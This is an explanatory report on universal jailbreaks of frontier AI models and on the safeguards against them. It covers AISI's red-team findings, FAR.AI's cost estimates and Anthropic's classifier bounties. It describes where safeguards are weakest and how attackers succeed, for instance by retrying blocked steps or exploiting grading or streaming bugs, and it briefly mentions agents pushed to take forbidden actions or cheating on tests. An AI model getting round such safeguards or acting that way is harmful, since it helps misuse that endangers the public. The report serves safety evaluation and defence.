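# Universal jailbreaks in frontier AI models and the uneven strength of safeguards against biological, cyber and other misuse

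## What a universal jailbreak is and how safeguards are tested

Companies that offer powerful AI models to the public use safeguards to try to prevent serious harm, such as someone building a biological weapon or breaking into a bank's computers. They train the model to decline certain requests, use other AI systems to check what goes in and comes out, and close the accounts of people who keep trying to misuse it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what the safeguards should prevent. No developer claims to have ruled jailbreaks out. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an announcement about one of its Claude models, Anthropic calls it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expects every model to have at least some jailbreaks of the most serious kind, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports that model's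 tests and safeguards. It is therefore useful to know how much a jailbreak lets a user do and how hard it is to find.

Jailbreaks differ in how many requests they work on. Suppose a school's homework assistant must not give away geography answers. One pupil finds an odd way of asking that gets it to name the longest river in France, but the method fails for mountains, capitals and even the longest river in Spain, so it is a narrow jailbreak. Another pupil finds a method that works for every geography question on the syllabus, with only the question changed, which makes it a universal jailbreak for geography. It may still fail for the history answers that the school also wants to withhold. Testers of real systems also mostly use "universal" in this limited sense, for a method that works throughout one type of misuse.

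### Testers and risk categories

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, tests the most capable AI models and attacks their safeguards to see whether they hold. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gathers two years of results. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was renamed in 2026, and NIST's official page on its work has the new name as its title, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of several developers' flagship models by FAR.AI, a research organisation that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic also attack their own systems and invite outsiders to do so. Authorised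 attacks of this kind are called red teaming.

Testers and developers do not all group misuse into the same risk categories. Timm and colleagues use five: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber, which covers hacking and malicious software. OpenAI treats biology and chemistry as one area and cybersecurity as another. NIST says its centre concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Developers also guard against other misuse, such as fraud, but the published searches for universal jailbreaks deal mainly with weapons and hacking. Timm and colleagues did not test other areas, but they suspect that safeguards which fail against weapons and hacking are weak elsewhere as well, because developers have put the most effort into guarding against biological weapons and hacking.

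### Four working definitions

The definitions in use all describe a universal jailbreak as a single method that works on many requests. They differ on how many requests it must work on and whether the answers must be of good quality.

| Tester | What the method must do | Numerical bar | Quality of the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Work across a range of malicious requests to a given model | None stated | Accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards |
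| FAR.AI (Timm and colleagues) | Work on most requests in at least one of five risk categories | 75% of 72 requests | Detailed and on topic; nobody checks accuracy |
| OpenAI | Succeed across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each | None stated | Outside the definition; OpenAI tests it separately |
| Anthropic | Unblock an entire class of harmful behaviours | None stated | Outside the definition |

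OpenAI requires less of its outside red-teamers than its own definition suggests. For GPT-5.6, they had to show a method that produced forbidden output on several examples. OpenAI then tested these methods on longer hacking tasks to find the ones that mattered most. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company judged severity first by how wide a range of forbidden output a jailbreak unlocks, and then by how much of its ability the model keeps when jailbroken.

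Anthropic ranks two kinds of jailbreak below the universal jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that is very unlikely to do harm and that the safeguards block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak elicits one specific harmful behaviour. A method that unlocks a quarter of the harmful behaviours in a field falls between narrow and universal, because a universal jailbreak covers an entire class. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published soon afterwards, addresses this gap by rating breadth in degrees.

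A hypothetical result shows how much the wording of these definitions can matter. Suppose a red-teamer tries one method on FAR.AI's 72 biological requests and gets 50 detailed answers, a rate of 69%. The method falls short of FAR.AI's 75% threshold, which would require 54 answers. It meets OpenAI's definition, since 50 is many and the red-teamer changed only the request. It also meets AISI's if the answers are about as accurate as an unprotected model's. Whether it meets Anthropic's depends on which 22 requests failed. If they are scattered across the field, the method bypasses the safeguards for more or less the whole class, but if they are all the requests about viruses, the safeguards still block a dangerous part of it.

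A second method might get detailed, on-topic answers to 60 of the 72 requests, but with half of the details wrong. FAR.AI would count this method as universal, while AISI would have good reason not to. Two testers can therefore report opposite results about the same model without either making a mistake, even if they spent the same amount of time testing it.

### The layers a request meets

The first layer is in the model itself. In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests, some from real use and some artificial, so that it declines them or gives a safe answer. OpenAI tests this layer with the other protections switched off, to make sure that the model's own behaviour is sound.

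Classifiers are separate and usually smaller AI systems that check the prompt, the answer or the model's internal activity and can block the answer. OpenAI describes a two-stage system for GPT-6 Astra. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking. A slower model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its rules, then identifies which kind of threat the text falls under, if any, and blocks the high-risk kinds. For the riskier uses, another classifier monitors the main model's internal activity. When that activity suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether to block the answer or let it continue.

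Every classifier needs a line between what to allow and what to block, and this line is hard to draw because much of the knowledge in these fields is dual use. Scanning a program for flaws, for example, helps both the person who repairs it and the person who attacks it. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign. For Fable 5, it aims to block the first two groups, along with a large fraction of the low-risk group as a safety margin. This margin causes false positives, in which the system turns away ordinary users' harmless requests, but it also means that a jailbreak that barely gets past the classifier tends to produce something of little use to an attacker.

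Account review is slower. OpenAI can send an account that crosses a set risk threshold to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. The company may then monitor the account more closely, restrict it or ban it. OpenAI calls this a coarse tool because its automated systems may also flag people doing valuable defensive work.

Vetted access, the last layer, exists largely for those people. OpenAI runs one programme for biology research and another for cyber defence, which give users with verified identities help that the public cannot get. Monitoring continues, and the highest-risk kinds of help stay blocked. Anthropic similarly gave a small number of trusted partners access to Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. Vetted access lets a developer be stricter with everyone else, because professionals have another way to get help,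 but it does not stop a jailbreak.

### Why one method has to beat several layers

Refusal training and classifiers both act in real time, and either can stop an answer on its own. The model can decline a prompt that no classifier flags, and a classifier can cut off a reply after the model has complied. A universal jailbreak has to get past all the real-time layers in the same attempt and keep doing so as the request changes.

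The layers' failures are correlated, because a prompt unlike anything in one layer's training data may be just as unfamiliar to the next. If the failures were independent, three layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss only one in a thousand. OpenAI trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the two. AISI warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its classifier is too weak to follow the conversation.

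Account review may come too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it still helps because severe harm usually takes many answers. OpenAI estimates that meaningfully helping a cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and expects that someone working on a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with problems along the way. For cyber misuse, it concludes that jailbreaks for single tasks matter comparatively little, because the attacker's effort would grow exponentially if each exchange needed its own jailbreak.

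A long attack's chance of success depends on what happens after a block. If one block ends the attempt, a 100-step attack in which each step has a 95% chance of getting through succeeds about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100), and the chance falls exponentially as steps are added. A universal jailbreak that works 99.9% of the time on each step would raise the 100-step success rate to about 90%. But if the attacker can retry blocked steps, the 95% method needs only about 105 tries on average to complete all 100 steps, and the number of tries grows in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially. Bans and restrictions make retrying harder, so OpenAI's argument depends on account review more than it may seem to.

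### Expert time, success rate and cost

Published tests express the strength of safeguards in three main ways, none of which measures harm directly.

Expert time is the number of hours that skilled red-teamers need to find a working universal jailbreak. It is the natural measure when testers always succeed, because a pass-or-fail result would then show no progress. AISI saw it rise about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The figure depends heavily on who is attacking and what they can see. Testers often have grey-box access, which reveals parts of the safeguards that are hidden from ordinary users. OpenAI reports that for GPT-5.6, AISI had the exact wording of the policies, the monitoring model's written reasoning and live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. An outsider would probably need longer, and a novice much longer. But a determined attacker has no deadline,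 and once someone publishes a method, the next person needs hardly any expert time. Luck also affects how long a single search takes, so small differences in hours mean little.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a given attack gets answered, so it depends on what counts as an answer. Timm and colleagues use three automated graders to score each response from 0 to 1. A success needs at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 on a checklist of harmful details. The graders' verdicts matched the team's hand labels on 89% of 600 responses. They wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, including a third of those in biology. The measured success rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and a biological jailbreak close to the 75% threshold is less likely to clear it than a cyber one.

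A success rate also does not measure whether the answers are correct or how much they would help anyone. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this, though they cite recent research in which jailbreaks can reduce a model's abilities, but this effect disappears as models become more capable. For cyber misuse, OpenAI checks more directly by counting the tasks an attacker can complete on a hacking benchmark while the safeguards are running, so an answer that does not work is not counted.

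The estimated cost of a universal jailbreak is the amount an attacker would expect to spend before finding one. A simple estimate divides total spending by the number of jailbreaks found, so a $1,000 search that finds ten gives $100 each. This is too low if the ten are slight variations on one idea, because an attacker who misses that idea misses all ten. Timm and colleagues correct for such near-duplicates. Where their search found no jailbreaks, they calculate a lower bound, which is the least an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend. Their estimates vary more than a hundredfold between models.

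The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they cover only the kinds of attack in its collection, so a model with a high estimate could still be vulnerable to a cheaper attack that FAR.AI never tried. The first edition leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which are often more expensive but also more powerful. Timm and colleagues say that, for attackers without their tools, the figures are a way to compare models, not an absolute price.

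## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of more than 30 systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing advanced AI models in November 2023. For two years it shared the results mainly with government and the AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI published with the full report in December 2025. In the report's chapter on safeguards, AISI says its red team found a universal jailbreak in every system it attacked. The effort this took varied widely, from 10 minutes of an expert's time to more than seven hours in the published examples.

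### How the red team works

The red team works with the companies whose systems it attacks. Each company gives the team access through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to the model, sometimes before the model's public release. When the team finds a weakness, it tells the company, which tries to fix it and reports back. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, quotes the team's leader, Xander Davies, as saying that the companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

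Because of this arrangement, each result describes a system at the time of the test. A jailbreak that AISI found may have stopped working by the time the public heard of it. AISI also notes that some of the models it tested had different safeguards from the public versions. The team found a jailbreak in every system it tested, but this doesn't show that every product on sale in December 2025 had a known, unfixed vulnerability.

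Davies describes universal jailbreaks as ones that let a user carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model, so the quality of the answers matters. If jailbreaking made a model much less capable, the safeguards would still provide some protection.

AISI found little protection of this kind. The jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information that was almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI gives no accuracy scores for the jailbroken answers, so it is hard to know how large the difference was. Comparing them with a similar model's answers is also a less exact test than using the same model with its safeguards switched off. Another AISI study suggests that an unprotected model can help considerably. People without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol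 for recreating a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

### How many systems the finding covers

AISI says that it has researched more than 30 frontier systems and found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It doesn't say how many systems' safeguards it attacked, so the number it jailbroke may be smaller than the number it researched. Its research also covers the systems' skills in hacking, chemistry and biology, their ability to act without supervision, and their effects on society. AISI states that it did not apply all of its methods in all of these areas.

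Other accounts from the institute don't give the number either. Beaumont, AISI's director, writes in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that the institute has tested more than 30 models, and that its red teaming of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. In a conference talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says that his team has worked with most of the frontier laboratories over two years and has jailbroken every model it tried. The number of systems is probably below 30, but it could be 10 or 25.

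The difference affects how much we can infer from the perfect record about systems AISI has not attacked. If the tested systems were a random sample and AISI had jailbroken 30 out of 30, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of all such systems would have withstood its attacks. With 10 out of 10, the limit would be about 26%. But the sample isn't random, because AISI concentrates on the most capable models and relies on companies that cooperate. Those companies probably take more care over safeguards than most, so the untested systems are more likely to have weaker safeguards than stronger ones.

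The claim is also stronger in some official documents than in others. In its report's summary, AISI says it found "vulnerabilities" in every system, which is a weaker claim than the chapter's "universal jailbreaks". The UK government's press release of 18 December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes every system as vulnerable to "some form of bypass", which would include even a narrow jailbreak.

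AISI's definitions of a universal jailbreak vary too. In the chapter, the jailbreak must work for a range of malicious requests to one model, while in the same report's glossary it can work across a range of models or requests. The shorter summary on the AI Security Institute's website refers to a range of harmful request *categories*, which would be much harder to meet. Only the chapter's definition fits the data well, because AISI reports separate search times for biological and other requests to the same system, which would make little sense if each jailbreak had to work for both. The safest reading is that, in each system tested, the team found at least one area of misuse in which a single method worked for a range of requests.

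### Ten minutes and seven hours

The chapter's main comparison is between two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. With the earlier system, it took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, and the model complied with 98% of the harmful requests. With the later system, it took more than seven hours and a new, complex attack, and the model complied with 89%. AISI warns that these rates don't show whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

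AISI describes this as an increase of about 40 times. Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, but the times are rounded, so the ratio is only approximate. If the shorter search took 8 minutes, the ratio would be about 53, and if it took 12, it would be 35.

For these two tests, 40 may be too low, because the longer search took more than seven hours and produced a somewhat worse jailbreak. It left 11% of the requests unanswered, compared with 2% for the earlier system's jailbreak. Finding an equally effective one might have taken even longer.

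The 40-fold increase may also overstate the change, because the 10 minutes don't include the work of whoever discovered the public weakness, while the seven hours include the work of inventing an attack. Part of the increase therefore comes from one system having a publicly known weakness and the other not having one. Removing such a weakness is a real gain, especially against people who couldn't invent an attack themselves, but it lasts only as long as the developer keeps finding and fixing attacks that become public.

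A larger problem is that the comparison covers only two systems. AISI doesn't name models or companies anywhere in the report, saying that it wants to illustrate broad trends rather than rank developers. Nothing in the report indicates that the two systems came from the same company, which matters because AISI found a tenfold difference between two developers' recent models, discussed below. If the earlier system came from a developer with weak safeguards and the later one from a developer with strong safeguards, a tenfold gap between the companies and a fourfold improvement over time would together produce the fortyfold difference.

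In its press release, the UK government writes that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours "between model generations". The data don't show such a rise across successive versions of one product or across the industry as a whole, though the wording suggests one or the other. They also don't support a growth rate. AISI did not forecast another 40-fold rise in the next six months, which would have brought the search to about 280 hours.

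Even so, Davies says that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take his team seven hours to jailbreak. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, called the improvement in safeguards "a really positive story". AISI links the progress to extra layers of protection that several companies had added: new safety training such as OpenAI's, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and more work on finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly.

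AISI argues that a delay of hours is valuable even if safeguards don't stop everyone. It expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, so some system with that ability will eventually have poor safeguards or none. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can postpone the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get. In the meantime, defenders can use the same ability for protection and governments can prepare. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer".

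The argument seems right to me but incomplete, because the least protected comparable system limits how long the buffer lasts.

 An attacker who would need many hours to break one model can turn to another that takes 30 minutes.

### Developers, risk categories and access

Three more AISI comparisons of expert time show how uneven progress has been. The table lists them with the main comparison, along with ratios calculated from the rounded times.

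| What differs | Shorter search | Longer search | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two leading systems, six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Two recent systems from different developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours | 10 |
| One system, non-biological against biological misuse | 10 minutes | About 5 hours | 30 |
| An open-weight system against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | About 5 hours | 15 |

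AISI labels each of the last three comparisons "+10x", even though the gap between risk categories is three times the gap between developers. The longer time in all three is about five hours, and AISI doesn't say whether they come from three separate tests or from one well-defended system that appears three times. If they come from one system, the table contains less independent evidence than it seems to.

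The improvement had not reached the whole industry. Both systems were recent and the expert sought the same kind of biological information from each, yet one developer's system took a tenth of the time to jailbreak. In its latest tests before the report, AISI still found systems that were vulnerable to basic, publicly available jailbreaks. It attributes the difference mainly to how much effort and money a company puts into building and testing its safeguards. Companies also choose which of their systems get their most advanced safeguards, so a developer's best result may not apply to its other models.

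The gap between risk categories is the most informative of the three because it compares requests to the same model. Davies says in his talk that biological requests covered by the safeguards took his team something like five hours to jailbreak, and other harmful requests more like 10 minutes. He attributes the difference to the companies' deliberate investment in protecting a subset of requests. For instance, a separate monitoring model may check only for biological misuse and leave everything else to the main model's refusals. AISI adds that misuse may be easier to block when few harmless requests resemble it.

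Davies thinks this explains much of the public confusion about jailbreaks. A company's system card can make a new model look very robust, yet within days people may be posting toxic output from it online. Both can be accurate, because the system card may describe the biological safeguards while the posts may involve requests those safeguards were never meant to catch.

The 10-minute figure is for "non-biological misuse", and AISI doesn't specify which requests it tried. These could include hacking, fraud and abusive language, and there is no reason to expect them to be equally easy. The figure therefore doesn't measure cyber safeguards specifically. The comparison also covers only one model. AISI says more generally that jailbreaks outside biology are often much easier to find, but it gives no other times.

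Protection can be patchy even within one category. AISI found that systems sometimes answered malicious requests without any jailbreak. So even if a universal jailbreak for a system takes a long time to find, an ordinary user could still come across gaps in its safeguards by asking.

Safeguards on open-weight models are especially weak because users can remove them. AISI warns of a milder form of this problem in closed models, when a developer lets customers train the model further or offers a version without some of the safeguards.

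### Capability and robustness

AISI found only a weak relationship between models' capability and their resistance to attacks. It compared their scores on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, with how well they withstood a collection of attacks, and found an R² of 0.097. More capable models might be expected to resist attacks better, since they should be better at recognising a harmful request in disguise. Davies recalls that people thought this when he was first getting into the field.

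R² measures the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. It runs from 0, where the line explains none of the variation, to 1, where every point lies on the line. An R² of 0.097 means that differences in capability account for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The corresponding correlation is the square root, about 0.31. Knowing a model's GPQA score would reduce the typical error in predicting its robustness by only about 5%.

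The attacks came from a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from eight developers for a share of $171,800 in prizes. The models acted as agents that could use tools to carry out tasks in 44 simulated settings. The attackers tried to make them leak confidential data, pursue unauthorised goals, take forbidden actions, or produce prohibited content such as malicious code and scams. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, with repeated successes against every model. The organisers then ran a selection of the successful attacks on a range of models to produce the robustness scores.

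According to both Davies and the paper, more capable models were on the whole slightly harder to attack. But the relationship was weak, with many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and clearly more capable, but it was not correspondingly more robust.

The paper's correlation of 0.31 comes from running the selected attacks on 19 models. With so few models, it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.67 (the usual 95% interval). Several of the models also came from the same developers, which makes them less informative than 19 unrelated ones. The data show that capability didn't guarantee robustness in early 2025, but it may still have had a moderate effect.

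The contest also tested something different from the biological tests. It looked at whether agents follow their instructions under attack, and it didn't include attempts to get help with biological weapons. It measured how often existing attacks worked, not how long an expert would need to find a new one. The models are also old now, and the relationship could have changed among the far more capable models released since.

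AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that go into them. The chart alone can't establish this because it doesn't measure effort. Better evidence comes from a single model that took 10 minutes to jailbreak for some requests and five hours for others. The model's general capability was the same in both tests, so that can't explain the 30-fold difference, but safeguards aimed at biology can.

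Davies doesn't expect investment to solve the problem. In his two years of testing, attackers developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. He thinks the field is a long way from stopping dedicated attackers and expects attacks to keep getting more complex.

### What has changed since December 2025

AISI intended to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, but its list of posts showed no second edition by late November 2026. In February 2026 it announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This fits the earlier record, and it makes hours of expert time a less complete measure of the effort an attack takes, because computers can do part of the search. Most of the red team's later posts cover other subjects, such as AI agents that cheat in tests or take unauthorised actions. As of 23 November, AISI had listed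 no red-team post that updated the count or withdrew the claim about every system.

In May 2026, the New York Times reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, though a major gap need not be a universal jailbreak. Davies's team had also recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The Star's reprint of the article, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is much longer than the 10 minutes for non-biological requests in the Trends Report, but the model and probably the requests were different.

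On 30 June 2026, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. That is consistent with AISI's run of successes, which covers only systems AISI has attacked. The announcement doesn't mention a test by AISI, and the government testers it names came from the American centre, CAISI.

AISI is also not guaranteed access to new models. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the institute had not received the newest Claude model before its release. AISI could still test such a model afterwards, but too late for any weaknesses it found to be fixed before the public could use the model.

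## Anthropic's classifiers against chemical and biological misuse

Anthropic's real-time monitoring uses filters called Constitutional Classifiers, named after the written rules, or constitution, from which Anthropic trains them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains the design and why it focuses on universal jailbreaks. Someone without scientific training who wants to make a weapon can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use to them, while one that works reliably across the whole subject is nearly as useful as a model without safeguards.

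### From written rules to a filter

The constitution lists allowed and forbidden kinds of content in plain English. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry and lists of common medicines, and forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues call the list of allowed content essential for limiting false positives.

A version of Claude that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes requests for every category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Software translates and rephrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model invents more attacks. Anthropic adds harmless text from contractors. Each synthetic example comes from a known category, so nobody has to label it by hand. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate a new training set.

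The first version used two classifiers, one to check the prompt and one to check the answer. The second scored the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system cut the answer off once the score crossed a threshold. This classifier was trained to predict from each partial answer whether the complete answer would be harmful, with a penalty for a wrong prediction at any position. The penalty trained it to flag harmful answers early, which matters because the system can't retract text the user has already received.

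Sharma and colleagues measured how much each safeguard helped by replaying a sample of prompts from their first red-teaming exercise. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and refusal training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is probably so low because the attackers had changed the meaning of many questions while trying to get past the filters.

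### The invited bug bounty

Anthropic published the results of two tests with human attackers in early 2025. They had different rules and different outcomes.

| | Invited bug bounty | Open demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 339 who passed the first question |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
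| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Success criterion | One method gets all ten answered, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives | One method gets detailed answers to all eight |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Four entrants answered all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary Claude traffic | No separate figure |
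| Computing cost | High, no figure | No separate figure |

For the first test, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws. The 405 people it invited included academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. A universal jailbreak would have earned up to $15,000. Participants knew in outline how the system worked, and for most of the programme they could submit a set of answers, learn which had passed and try once more.

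"Over 3,000 hours" is a cautious figure. The best estimate from usage logs is 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), but it relies partly on participants' self-reported hours and may be too high.

None of the 113 reports got the model to answer all ten questions. Nine got it to answer more than six with half the detail an unprotected model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report got more than five answers, and no participant got more than six even with all their reports combined. The results depended heavily on the choice of questions, since more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest and only four on the hardest. If all ten questions had been easy, someone might well have found a universal jailbreak.

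The scores probably overstate some of the partial successes, because many of the best reports exploited the automatic grading more than any gap in the classifiers. One report appeared to get answers to every question, but a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this as a failure of the classifiers. That is fair as a judgement of the method, but an attacker would benefit whichever part of the system failed. Anthropic has since said that it treats jailbreaks caused by such errors as real vulnerabilities.

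Sharma and colleagues modelled a weapons project as a chain of steps to connect the result to actual harm. They gave each step a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, which was the rate for their most successful participant. A ten-step project that needed a detailed answer at every step would succeed about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). They present the model only as an illustration, and it leaves out retries and other sources of information.

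The prototype withstood the bounty partly because Anthropic put robustness first. It built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were guarding, so checking a conversation took a lot of computing. It also set the thresholds so strictly that the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A filter that refused everything would have withstood the bounty too, so the result shows that robustness is possible with heavy computing and frequent refusals, but the prototype required far too much of both for a product.

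Anthropic then built a cheaper version with classifiers based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. It guarded against chemical weapons only. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Part of the drop in refusals from 44% probably came from the narrower scope, because the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when it used the prototype's broader rules.

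*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the paper, reports that in automated tests of this version, 86% of 10,000 synthetic attacks succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded against Claude with the classifiers. But a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to the defence, so Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind.

### The open demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, but included only those who got past the first question, so more people may have tried. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal. It judged another borderline because that method needed parts of the answer supplied in advance and substantial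 changes between some questions. The other two didn't meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four successful participants needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after passing seven questions, they spent at least three more hours on the eighth. So a jailbreak that counts as universal may still need hours of adjustment before it works on a new question.

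The answers also contained less than an unprotected model would have given. Anthropic scored each answer by how many key details it included. Across the eight questions, the average passing scores added up to about 69% of the unprotected model's total. Anthropic describes the unprotected scores as consistently much higher, but on the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly better (4.8 against 4.4). Participants moved on as soon as they passed, so they might have scored higher if they had kept trying.

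The winners showed that members of the public could find a universal jailbreak for this system within a week. They didn't show that it would have worked for biological weapons, or that anyone could have followed the answers in a laboratory. They also had the help of an automatic grader that showed at once whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could find out only by trying the instructions. Another advantage was that Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could have investigated the accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fixed the weakness.

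The prototype may have been stronger than the system in the demonstration, but the two results are weak evidence for this. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at random at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, a search of 4,720 hours would still turn up none about 28% of the time. Attackers in the demonstration also got much more feedback than those in the bounty, who had a single retry.

### Protections for Claude Opus 4

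When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. These are for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the move as a precaution, taken because the company couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was such a model.

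At first, the classifiers in the package covered only biological weapons, although the demonstration had been about chemical ones. They were smaller than the classifiers in the earlier tests, and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic warned that the product might therefore be less robust than those tests implied.

Before the release, Anthropic tested the new classifiers by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions. This produced 10,000 attacks, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. Anthropic also replayed attacks that had worked in external testing of an early version. The bug-bounty prototype missed 6.9% of these, and the new system missed 1.7%. Those attackers had been working against an older system, though, so people who could study the new one would probably do better.

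Red-teamers found several methods that extracted dangerous information from the system, though most of that information was badly degraded. Anthropic says it had effective fixes for all of these methods. It expected people to find more, so its safeguards include ways to detect and fix failures. Slower but more accurate classifiers review conversations afterwards, outside firms monitor forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and a permanent bug bounty pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions from the classifiers.

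Anthropic repairs a weakness in a classifier by having a language model write many variations on the reported jailbreak and retraining the classifier on them. In a test on about 16,000 old red-teaming prompts, training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it can take days. The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless material. On one set of difficult biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

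With these safeguards in place, Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on one day in every five to ten (at most about 73 days a year), or less often. This is easier to accept if a weapons project needs help over weeks or months, as Anthropic assumes, because a fix would then interrupt the attacker. Anthropic admits that it isn't certain of this. Someone might quickly get a complete plan out of the model and carry it out alone. The safeguards are weaker against that kind of misuse, and Anthropic did not design them to stop narrow jailbreaks.

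### Constitutional Classifiers++

More red teaming showed that the original design was easier to break than the first bounty had suggested. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a version that guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. As in the demonstration, a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight questions, here with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues also count "high-risk vulnerabilities", methods that get answers to at least six.

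Anthropic responded with three changes to the design. The first replaces the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks each answer together with its prompt, because some answers look harmless until one knows what the user asked. This made jailbreaks harder to find but raised the safeguards' computing cost by 50%, since a larger model had to check every answer.

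The second change brings compute use back down by checking conversations in two stages, as OpenAI's system for GPT-6 Astra also does. The small first classifier passes about a tenth of conversations to a stronger one. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

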